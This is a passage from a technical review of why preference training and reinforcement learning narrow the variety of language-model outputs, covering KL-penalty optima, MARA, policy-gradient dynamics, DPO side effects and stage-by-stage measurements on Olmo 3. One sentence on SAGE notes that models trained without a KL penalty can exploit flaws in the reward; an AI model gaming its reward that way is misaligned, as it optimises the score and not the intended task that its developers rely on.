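Quality fell at high values of w, and the best results came from settings between ordinary DPO and full preference matching. Slocum and colleagues suggest that favoring the majority filters out some random labeling errors. The formula suggests another reason. With a beta of 0.1 and w at 1, a response that is a million times less likely under the reference model than another with the same reward becomes only four times less likely, so the reward has to exclude far more bad text.

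### Reversing the penalty

Researchers call the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), reverse KL and call KL(π_ref‖π) forward KL. Only forward KL becomes infinite when the new model gives zero probability to an answer the reference model can produce, so many expect a model trained with reverse KL to settle on one good answer and a model trained with forward KL to cover them all.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this expectation comes from a different problem, fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. In that case, minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it over both. A model flexible enough to have two peaks can match the target exactly under either measure.

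A forward KL penalty does something else, because it changes the target. The best policy becomes

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the 60/40 reference model and a reward gap of 0.405, A gets 69% at a beta of 1, 91.5% at 0.1 and 99.0% at 0.01. This is still narrow, but B's share at 0.01 is about 1%, instead of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ with the usual penalty. At small betas, B's share falls roughly in proportion to beta instead of exponentially.

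That difference may help explain why other researchers report gains from changing the divergence. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li et al. (2026) used forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) in RLVR for mathematics and database queries, and both pass@1 and pass@k improved. Their method, which they compare to rehearsal, keeps returning to responses sampled from the initial model. This could preserve answers during training even if the final optimum were narrow, so their results don't contradict the analysis by GX-Chen and colleagues.

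### When rewards are equal

If A and B have the same reward, the exponential in the ratio formula is 1, and A stays 1.5 times as likely as B at every beta. The ratio also stays 1.5 under a forward KL penalty, because equal rewards give A and B the same denominator.

Suppose a reference model solves a hard problem by a common method 30% of the time and by a rare method 0.1% of the time, and is wrong the other 69.9%. As beta approaches zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed. That model uses the common method 99.7% of the time and the rare one 0.3%. This narrowing removes only errors and makes the rare method about three times as likely as before, but the common method is still 300 times as likely as the rare one.

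GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward response to have a high probability. That is a stricter standard than preserving the variety the model already had. When rewards are equal, the best policy keeps a 60/40 split between two responses, which few people would call collapse. If earlier fine-tuning has produced a 95/5 split, the best policy keeps that too.

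Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards in three steps:

1. Sample a batch of responses and set a threshold above which a response counts as good.
2. Choose the good response with the highest probability under the reference model as the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good response y with r(z) + β(ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)), and leave the other rewards unchanged.

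Inserting the new reward into the formula for π* gives every good response the same probability. In the 60/40 case with rewards of 1 and a beta of 0.1, A is the anchor and B's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln 1.5, or about 1.04, which makes the best policy 50/50. This small increase is enough because the best policy is very sensitive to differences in reward, which is also why a small accidental gap makes one response nearly certain.

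MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual responses, though, and one answer can have many wordings. If A has ten acceptable wordings and B has one, the best policy gives A 10/11 of the probability. The threshold also has to be reliable, because any bad response that passes it gets the same boost as a good one.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability. If training holds the divided reward fixed during each update, this amounts to maximum likelihood with each outcome weighted by its reward. Two equally rewarded outcomes then end up at 50/50, even without a KL penalty. *SAGE* keeps the penalty, because models without one can exploit flaws in the reward, but changes the penalty's reference policy to encourage underused lines of reasoning where several look plausible.

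GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on three tasks. In the first, Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a random integer, 1 or 2, and either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended with a single answer, across several betas and random seeds. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often.

The second task was open-ended chat, with a learned reward model and Qwen3-1.7B. GRPO and RLOO are standard algorithms that compare each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

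| Training | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity | Reward from a separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

The standard errors for the number of distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward KL version of MARA shows much of a gain. Ordinary training had barely lowered that number, and MARA did not recover the lost semantic diversity. These results are weak evidence on whether MARA can reverse collapse, although its responses did score better.

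In the third task, chemical language models searched for drug-like molecules with a fixed budget of reward evaluations. MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules on average than the standard method, and its molecules were about as structurally varied.

### When training misses the optimum

The experiment with 1 and 2 doesn't quite fit the theory. Both answers earned the same reward, so the best policy would have kept the base model's ratio between them. Instead, the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model favored, but a few settled on 2, which the best policy would never have favored. Something other than the optimum must have caused at least part of the collapse.

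One possibility is that the model can't represent the optimum. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the starting model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The model in training chooses each token based only on the previous one, so after a middle token of 1, its choice can't depend on whether the sequence began with 0 or 2.

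At a beta of 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by copying the previous token. The filtered model would have given about half its probability to the other six correct sequences. At a beta of 0.1, training put 97% on 000 alone.

Even this limited model can do better than always producing 000. If it starts with any of the three tokens and then copies it, it is also always right and stays closer to the starting model, so it scores higher on the objective. The limited memory can account for the fall from nine sequences to three, but the fall from three to one must come from the search. Dymetman also found that a model with enough memory to represent all nine sequences still collapsed at small betas, though much less if it started from the solution for a larger beta.

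A different divergence, forward KL, could preserve more answers, but the limited model that best covered the filtered model by this measure was correct only 39% of the time.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, studied this trade-off in a real language model. They accept the filtered model as the right target and attribute the loss of variety to how training approximates it. The usual training objective minimizes the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π*), which heavily penalizes wrong answers but only lightly penalizes leaving out correct ones. Their method uses a family of divergences that ranges from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1.

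They trained a theorem-proving model with 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs automatically. They then sampled 256 proofs for each of 200 held-out problems. In the table, a problem is easy if at least 80% of the attempts succeed, and solved if at least one does.

| Training | Problems that became easy | Solved before, unsolved after | Unsolved before, solved after |
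|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 81 | 24 | 3 |
| GRPO, beta of 0.1 | 34 | 3 | 4 |
| α = 0.999 | 68 | 16 | 6 |
| α = 0.25 | 26 | 3 | 7 |

GRPO without a penalty made the most problems easy, but the model also stopped solving 24 problems it had solved before. A policy that maximized the expected reward would solve all 24 on every attempt. A fall in pass@k under RLVR therefore can't be a property of the best policy, whereas collapse under unequal preference rewards is.

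Setting α to 0.25 gave the highest pass@256 of any method, while values near 1 matched ordinary reinforcement learning on pass@1. An ordinary KL penalty with a beta of 0.1 prevented as many losses as the new divergence, so the strength of the penalty seems to matter at least as much as its form. The evidence comes from one task and one base model.

Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the divergence matters because it changes the best policy a limited model can represent or because it changes the path training takes. They suggest raising α gradually during training. If a model trained this way kept more variety than one trained at a high α from the start, the training path would explain at least part of the divergence's effect.

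## How training on a model's own samples favors the answer it already gives

Reinforcement learning can end up producing only one of two answers even when both earn the same reward and the best policy could keep both. It learns only from responses the model has just produced, and a common answer appears among them more often than a rare one.

### One update

Policy-gradient methods, which include the GRPO algorithm used in RLVR, repeat four steps:

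1. Sample responses to a prompt from the current model.
2. Score each response.
3. Subtract the average score, which leaves each response with a positive or negative advantage.
4. Raise the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lower the rest, in proportion to the advantage. Then sample again from the changed model.

Suppose a model gives A 50% of the time and B 10%, both correct with a reward of 1, and gives a wrong answer the other 40% of the time, with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.6, so the advantage is +0.4 for A and B and −0.6 for the wrong answer. Each sample of A gets the same push as each sample of B, but there are five times as many samples of A. If every answer has its own logit, the average change in that logit is the answer's probability times its advantage:

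- A: 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.20
- B: 0.1 × 0.4 = +0.04
- Wrong answer: 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.24

With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 59.3%, 10.1% and 30.6%. B's probability rises slightly, but A is now 5.9 times as likely as B, up from 5 times.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove that with rewards of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty, the policy-gradient loss is the same as the SFT loss on the model's own correct samples. In the example, five-sixths of those samples are A and one-sixth are B. SFT on a fixed set of them would eventually settle at 83% A and 17% B. Policy-gradient training draws a new set from a model whose ratio of A to B has already risen from 5 to 1 to 5.9 to 1, and B never regains the share it lost.

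The table follows these average updates in very small steps.

| Wrong answers | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| 10% | 82% | 8% | 11 |
| 1% | 96% | 3% | 33 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 1% | 102 |

B always receives full reward but loses nine-tenths of its probability. B's logit rises by at most 0.22 in total, however long training continues, while A's can rise without limit.

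### Equal and unequal rewards

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* gives the general rule for these average updates. For two answers i and j with advantages a_i and a_j,

rate of change of ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

In the example, that is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. When A and B have equal rewards, the rate equals the gap between their probabilities times the share of wrong answers. It is zero only if A and B are exactly tied or the model makes no mistakes at all. (The paper's abstract describes the growth as linear in the difference in reward, which would leave equally good answers alone. The theorem does not imply that.)

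A common answer can also gain probability faster than a better one. If A's reward is 0.9 instead of 1, the first update is +0.175 for A and +0.045 for B. The paper concludes that the answer with the strongest initial update wins permanently, but its equation doesn't support this when rewards differ. Once the errors are almost gone and A has nearly all the probability, the average reward is slightly above 0.9. A's advantage is then slightly negative, B's is about 0.1, and B starts to recover. This recovery can be very slow. If B has fallen to 0.1%, its logit rises by about 0.0001 per update, and at that rate it would take around 10,000 updates to rise by 1.

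### What chance adds

Real training uses a few samples rather than an average over all possible samples. Suppose the model now gives only the correct answers, A and B. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, can skip the subtraction in step 3, so every correct sample still changes the model. Drawing A increases A's lead in logits by 2 × step size × B's probability, and drawing B reduces it by 2 × step size × A's probability. These changes cancel on average.

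The updates don't cancel in any particular run. With a step size of 0.1, a model at 50/50 moves by 0.1 one way or the other on the first draw. A model at 99/1 draws answer A 99 times in 100, and each of those draws moves it by only 0.002. The model therefore moves away from an even split quickly but away from a strong preference very slowly, so after long training it will almost always strongly favor one answer. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a model choosing among valid next steps, showing that the expected KL divergence from an even split never decreases, even after the model has reached perfect accuracy.

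GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so a group with only correct responses causes no update. Random variation in sampling can then change the model only through groups that contain a mistake. At an error rate of 1%, about 8% of eight-response groups contain one.

In SFT experiments, Dang and colleagues found that models settled on one line of reasoning. They also state a theorem that, without a KL penalty, REINFORCE and GRPO converge with probability 1 to a policy that always gives the same good answer. They assume several equally good answers with a reward of 1, one bad answer with a reward of 0, a separate logit for each answer, and a small enough step size.

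The proof has a gap. It needs an upper bound on the average of e^(−u), where u is the amount by which the leading answer extends its lead in one update, but the paper derives a lower bound on the average of e^u. The difference matters once the errors are gone, because A's lead over B under REINFORCE is then a random walk with no drift, which eventually returns to zero. The model would spend nearly all its time close to one answer, but which answer could change. For a training run of ordinary length, the practical conclusion is much the same.

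They show that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good answers keep their initial proportions relative to one another, as the formula for the best policy predicts.

The two papers reach the same conclusion for different reasons. *Expected Return* averages over the randomness of sampling, so two equally good answers stay tied if they start out exactly equally likely, and otherwise the more common one always wins. Dang and colleagues keep that randomness, so ties break and a rarer answer can win. This would explain why a few of the runs in which GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded 1 and 2 equally ended on 2, although the base model favored 1. But the table above involves no randomness, so collapse doesn't require sampling noise when the model starts out favoring one good answer over another and makes some mistakes.

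Wang and colleagues observed this process in a one-layer language model trained to find routes through a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training routes. After that, the number of distinct correct routes in 100 samples kept falling until the model gave only one route for each pair of points, and its accuracy on new pairs got worse. A KL penalty preserved variety but limited training accuracy.

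### Pushing down the loser

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so a common answer doesn't gain by being sampled more often. But the way DPO lowers the rejected response has a similar effect. DPO raises the preferred response with an ordinary SFT update and lowers the rejected one with an SFT update in reverse, which changes each logit in proportion to probability minus label. Suppose the next token of the rejected response has a probability of 0.1, and two alternatives have 0.6 and 0.3. The logits change in proportion to −0.9, +0.6 and +0.3. The logit of the alternative that was already most likely rises the most, whether or not that token appears in the preferred response.

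DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, relative to the same ratio under the reference model. If the winner falls from 10% to 5% while the loser falls from 10% to 0.5%, the ratio improves tenfold and the loss goes down, even though 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses. Lowering the loser also becomes the easier way to reduce the loss, because taking 0.1 percentage points from the loser now reduces it about ten times as much as giving 0.1 points to the winner.

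*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on both effects. Ren and Sutherland described how lowering the probability of rejected tokens squeezes probability toward tokens the model already favored. Razin and colleagues coined the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's own probability. Yuan and colleagues showed that the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses are entangled, so their probabilities tend to move together.

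In an extreme case reported in ECHO, Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses about driving, using a loss that compares average log-probabilities per token. On new lists, the model ranked the best response first 99.5% of the time. But of the probability that training moved away from the base model's usual tokens, 89% went to one obscure token, "textt", and almost every response degenerated into repeating it. Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed when trained with this loss.

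They traced the collapse to the vector from which the model computes its logits. Training had added nearly the same shift to this vector at every position, for both winners and losers. The shift raised the logit of one token everywhere but barely affected the loss, which depends only on differences between winners and losers. Adding the shift to an untrained model reproduced the collapse, while adding random shifts of the same size did not.

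Ordinary DPO did not collapse, even with three times as much training. Li and colleagues attribute this to how soon each loss stops widening the gap between winner and loser. Their per-token loss keeps widening it until it reaches about 42 nats per token, whereas DPO, which sums over the whole response, nearly stops at about 0.3. SimPO, a related method that stops at about 2.4, collapsed in two long runs that trained all the parameters. This kind of collapse produces gibberish, so it doesn't explain why a chatbot always picks the same good joke, but it shows that we can tell very little from a model's accuracy at ranking pairs about where the rest of the probability has gone.

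### Where the alternatives disappear

For most tasks, nobody knows all the correct responses, so it is hard to measure how many a model has lost. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids this problem by using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, such as all the ways to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. Zhou and Li followed one model trained with PPO, an older policy-gradient algorithm, and another trained with GRPO, and drew 320 samples per problem.

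| Training run and step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

The base model rarely used the required format, which probably accounts for much of the early rise in the PPO run. After step 50, the model became more than five times as accurate on a single attempt but found only a third as many solutions. The share of solutions found fell from 56% to 29% even on the 58 problems it solved at both steps, so the decline was not only due to problems it had stopped solving. In the GRPO run, the later model produced three and a half times as many correct samples as the earlier one, but they contained fewer distinct solutions.

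Most of the narrowing happened before the first arithmetic operation. Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by a program and measured how much less likely each one became during training. In the PPO run, the log-probability per token fell by 4.50 nats up to the first operation and by 0.28 nats after it. On average, early tokens became about 90 times less likely and later tokens about 1.3 times less likely. In the GRPO run, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71 nats.

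The trained models could still finish many of the solutions they no longer started. When Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operation, such as "4 ×", the late PPO model completed a solution of that kind 21% of the time, compared with 2% without it. Some increase is automatic, because supplying the start rules out solutions that begin differently. But the earlier model, given the same start, succeeded only 11% of the time. The GRPO model improved less, from 13% to 19%. For 28 openings that the PPO model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 samples at step 275, the success rate from a supplied start was 48% at step 50 and 53% at step 275, a difference within the margin of error.

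So the model could still produce most of these solutions, as one would expect if training had reinforced one opening at the expense of others. Zhou and Li also tried the remedy that Dang and colleagues used for SFT, blending some of the late PPO model's layers with their weights from step 50. With 64 samples per problem, this raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% without reducing accuracy.

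Longer mathematics problems showed a similar pattern. In one, the solver must work out how many cookies a baker made last year from a final count of 110 after several changes. Of the base model's 59 correct solutions, 10 worked backward from 110. After RLVR, none of 64 did, and 53 set up the same equation. Across six benchmarks, the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 41% in a 14-billion-parameter model. Pass@64 hardly changed, so the models lost variety in their methods more than the ability to reach correct answers. Olmo 3, which had gone through SFT and DPO before RLVR, kept most of its variety in first calculations.

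Zhou and Li also trained a model by SFT on several listed solutions per problem. This model found 71% of all solutions with a pass@1 of 33%, whereas the late GRPO model found 27% with a pass@1 of 43%. The SFT model's training data contained the alternative solutions, while the GRPO model could train on them only if it kept sampling them itself.

Much of the narrowing may come from training on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time, 83% of groups of eight responses contain both right and wrong answers, so GRPO keeps updating on that problem even though at least one of eight attempts almost always succeeds. At a 1% success rate, only 8% of groups are mixed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that most updates went to problems where further training could barely improve pass@k at high k. Giving those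 problems less weight raised average pass@k but noticeably lowered pass@1. The experiments used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

### Rewarding a set instead of a single response

*Expected Return* divides each reward by the answer's current probability, which cancels the advantage that common answers get from being sampled more often. An answer's logit then changes, on average, by its reward minus its probability times the sum of all rewards. In the first example, A's logit changes by 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, B's by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = +0.8, and the wrong answer's by −0.8. The logits stop changing, on average, when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward.

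With unequal rewards, this rule no longer puts all the probability on the best answer. If one answer has a reward of 1 and 99 others have a reward of 0.1, the best answer gets only 9% of the probability. That is acceptable only if the poorer answers are good enough to show users.

The method estimates an answer's probability from its frequency in the sampled group. On puzzles with several valid solutions, it recovered 44%, 90% and 61% of them in three kinds of task, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for GRPO. The 44% came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and limit on small probabilities. The worst combination recovered 18%, barely more than GRPO's 16%. The method also requires a way to tell whether two responses give the same answer, which is simple for puzzles but not for essays.

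*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMPO, which adds a second loss to GRPO. DMPO gives each response in a group a target share proportional to exp(reward/α). With α = 1 and a group containing one A, one B and one wrong response, the targets are 42%, 42% and 16%, however unlikely the model was to produce B. The added loss is the squared difference between these targets and the shares implied by the model's average log-probabilities per token. It covers only the responses in the group, so it doesn't protect an answer that wasn't sampled.

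Li and colleagues tested DMPO on optimization problems such as finding a short route through many cities. With invalid solutions counted as zero, DMPO's solutions averaged 43.9% of the quality of a reference program's, against 40.1% for GRPO. Accuracy on mathematics was 44.5% for DMPO and 42.5% for GRPO. Li and colleagues take the better solutions as a sign of more exploration. However, the evidence that DMPO keeps more answers is weaker than the evidence that it finds better ones, because the main results don't count distinct solutions and the DMPO model had lower entropy than the GRPO model.

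MODA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), directly rewards differences between responses. For each prompt, the model writes six responses, each under a different role instruction, such as "You are role 1". Each response earns a quality reward. If its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's responses to the same prompt, it also earns a bonus for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five. If five responses give answer A and one gives B, the one giving B earns a large bonus and the others earn almost none.

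The trained Qwen3-8B model gave 40 different shades when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, while the original gave about 18. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the average distance in meaning between responses rose from 0.16 to 0.42 across four sets of open-ended tasks, compared with 0.27 for DivPO. Variety hardly changed on one of the four sets, which asks for ideas for scientific papers. Average accuracy on general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%.

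The role numbers alone don't explain the gain, because MODA scored 77% higher than the original model with the same role instructions. The threshold was also necessary. Training on the bonus without it gave the most varied responses, but accuracy collapsed when the roles were in use.

When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times, while MODA's six roles each named a different book. Four of those books had "night" in the title, including the thriller *The Night Fire*, which seems an odd choice for a book that "often appears in top book lists". All the variety scores come from prompts with role numbers, so part of the gain is variety across six slightly different prompts. A model could score well on such a test even if it always gave the same answer for a given role.

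## How much variety each training stage removes

Likelihood training, preference labels and reinforcement learning can each reduce the variety of a model's answers. Researchers measure how much each stage does so in practice by comparing versions of the same model saved between stages. Karouzos and colleagues made the broadest such comparison, using 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, the Think and Instruct models after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR, and six RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO.

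The tests covered 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt and used a separate model to turn each response into a vector representing its meaning. The semantic diversity score is the average cosine distance between these vectors, which is 0 if all the responses mean the same thing and about 1 if they are unrelated. For Think, the score covers only the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

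The table shows the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models both ended up with about a third of the base model's diversity, but nearly all of Think's loss occurred at SFT, while a large part of Instruct's occurred at DPO.

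The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety, but they had learned little. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they got between 50% and 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Zhou and Li's reinforcement learning runs raised accuracy many times over, and they did narrow the models. The RL-Zero results are therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety.

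Individual tasks also differ widely from the averages. DPO removed more variety from Instruct than SFT did on only six of the 15 tasks, including news summaries and the harder mathematics. On stories, Instruct lost 49 points at SFT and 9 at DPO, and on contested values it lost 65 and 11. For these open-ended requests, where variety matters most, SFT removed more variety than DPO in both Think and Instruct.

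### The same method on different data

DPO removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, a difference Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the SFT data. Think was trained on the reasoning traces of two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and this had already removed most of the variety that DPO could have removed. Instruct's examples came from more sources, including three generations of GPT models, so it had more variety left when DPO began. Both sets had over two million examples, so the shortage of data that narrowed some of Skobelev and colleagues' models is unlikely to explain the difference.

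DPO also removed a larger share of Instruct's remaining variety, taking more than a third of its 62 points but about a tenth of Think's 38. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO makes only small updates when the preferred and rejected responses are both close to what the model already generates. That would make sense if the pairs came from the model itself, but the Olmo developers took them from other models. Instruct's preference data also differed from Think's in including multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model, which might have narrowed Think just as much if it had been trained on them.

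A bigger problem with the comparison is that Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model, so the −38 in the table is the net result of a fall of 62 points and a recovery of 24. The recovery shows that a second round of SFT on broader data can widen a narrow model, but not what the same data would have done to the base model. The two SFT sets also differ in more than their number of sources, since Instruct's has no reasoning traces and includes examples of calling software tools. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine the collapse, though in places they say only that the stage of collapse "co-varies" with the data. Their comparison can't establish the stronger claim because they used existing models and did not vary the data themselves. The controlled story experiment by Springer and colleagues is better evidence that narrow data cause narrow output.

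They did test one possible difference, the habit of reasoning before answering, by inserting an empty reasoning block at the start of each response so that Think skipped its reasoning. On most tasks the answers stayed just as narrow. On contested values, for example, the score went from 0.09 to 0.10, against 0.41 for the base model. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that no task recovered its variety, but their scores for summaries contradict the second claim. Diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and also rose a lot on two sets of news articles. But the summaries got worse. A judge model preferred Think's Reddit summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 12.5% without it, so some of the recovered variety probably came from bad summaries.

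### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

A model that makes many different mistakes scores well on diversity. To separate these mistakes from useful variety, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with automatic checks, once over all 16 responses and once over only the correct ones. If the overall score falls while diversity among the correct responses stays the same, training has only removed errors. If both fall by the same amount, the model has lost useful variety.

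They report that genuine narrowing accounts for 83% of the loss of variety on IFEval, which tests instructions that software can check, such as a minimum length. The share is 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP (a set of short Python problems), and under 10% on HumanEval (another programming set). The table gives the scores behind three of these comparisons.

| Task | Base, all responses | Base, correct only | Think, all responses | Think, correct only | Instruct, all responses | Instruct, correct only |
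|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.154 | 0.155 |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.058 |

These scores imply larger shares than the published ones. For Think on MBPP, diversity fell by 0.202 across all responses and by 0.132 across correct ones, so genuine narrowing would account for 65% of the loss. The same calculation gives 62% for Instruct on MBPP and between 91% and 95% for the two models on IFEval. The share is still much higher on IFEval than on MBPP, but on MBPP it is now more than half.

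Both sets of shares are approximate, because the correct-only score covers only problems with at least two correct responses. On MBPP, the base model was right in 19% of attempts and Think in 44%, so the base model's score comes from fewer and probably easier problems.

A further check for programs compares the structure of correct solutions instead of their meaning. On MBPP, the average structural distance between two correct programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval, it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53. This fits the finding that more of the narrowing is genuine on MBPP than on HumanEval.

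On GSM8K, the lost variety barely reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, which was 94% to 97% for every version. Taking a majority vote over the 16 attempts helped the base model much more than Think, raising accuracy from 56% to 80% for the base model and from 93.0% to 93.4% for Think. Voting made every version slightly worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

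### Why wording can spread while meaning narrows

On stories, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for Think, but the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The wording score counts distinct phrases of one to five words across all 16 responses, with a correction for length. Sixteen differently worded stories about the same lonely lighthouse keeper would score high on wording and low on semantic diversity.

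Part of the rise probably comes from repetition within the base model's stories. The wording score treats a phrase repeated within one story like a phrase shared by two stories, so a model that gets stuck in loops scores badly. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) reports that base models asked for a story often produce repetitive text, and low sampling temperatures make loops more likely. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6. When they raised it to 1 for the base model, its wording score on stories rose by half, while its semantic diversity rose by only 9%. On GSM8K, where a solution leaves less room for new phrasing, Think's wording was less varied than the base model's.

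A third measure uses a classifier to judge whether sentences from two responses imply or contradict each other. The score is 0 if the sentences imply each other, 1 if they are unrelated and more than 1 if they mostly conflict. On contested values, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95, although semantic diversity had fallen by almost four-fifths in both trained models. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's score reflected different opinions or just inconsistency. The measure pairs sentences by their position in each response. In long responses, such pairs are often unrelated even when both responses support the same position, which would keep the score near 1 for any model.

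### Studies that blame other stages

Kirk and colleagues attributed the loss of variety to RLHF. On summaries of Reddit posts, their RLHF model had much less variety per prompt than their SFT model in both wording and meaning, though the contradiction measure showed no real difference. They did not include the base model in these measurements, so they could not tell how much variety SFT had already removed. Their SFT data also differed from Olmo's. They used about 120,000 posts with summaries written by Reddit users, and that many human authors should leave a model more variety to lose at the next stage than two teacher models would.

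In the same study, strengthening the KL penalty reduced variety per prompt further. The formula for the optimal policy predicts the opposite, so the trained models were presumably some way from that optimum. When the same reward model was used only to pick the best of 16 SFT responses, variety across prompts was at least as high as under SFT, in both wording and meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain why RLHF reduced it.

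Karouzos and colleagues cite *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* as tracing the loss of variety in creative tasks to the reward step. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* also found less conceptual diversity in preference-tuned models than in base or instruction-tuned versions. The loss appears to come from SFT in reasoning tasks, where *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* found that pass@k fell during SFT and that later reinforcement learning did not restore it.

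Peeperkorn and colleagues found that variety fell most at DPO. They had two earlier models, OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B, write 50 stories per prompt for 53 writing prompts from Reddit. Both models date from 2024, before DeepSeek-R1, so their SFT data were probably closer to Instruct's than to Think's. But the SFT data can't fully explain the larger drop at DPO, since Instruct also lost more variety at SFT than at DPO when it wrote stories.

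The sampling temperature could account for some of the disagreement. Peeperkorn and colleagues used a temperature of 1, while Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6. Suppose a base model splits its answers 60/40, SFT changes the split to 80/20 and DPO changes it to 95/5. A lower temperature sharpens all three splits, but it affects the measured losses unequally:

| Temperature | Effective answers, base | After SFT | After DPO | Share of the loss at SFT |
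|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 1.81 | 1.20 | 1.01 | 77% |

At a temperature of 0.6, the SFT model already looks almost collapsed, so DPO has little variety left to remove. Both rows use the same models. Karouzos and colleagues tested the effect of temperature on the base model but not on the later versions, so their results don't rule out that temperature affects how much variety each stage appears to remove.

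Even within a single study, the choice of measure can also change which stage appears responsible for the loss of variety. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave four OLMo 32B checkpoints the openings of more than 3,000 published stories, most of them from *The New Yorker*, and had them write the rest five times for each opening. They measured variety in writing style, using vectors designed to ignore content.

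| Variety in style | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across stories (human authors = 1) | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Across five continuations of one opening (base = 1) | 1 | 0.83 | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |

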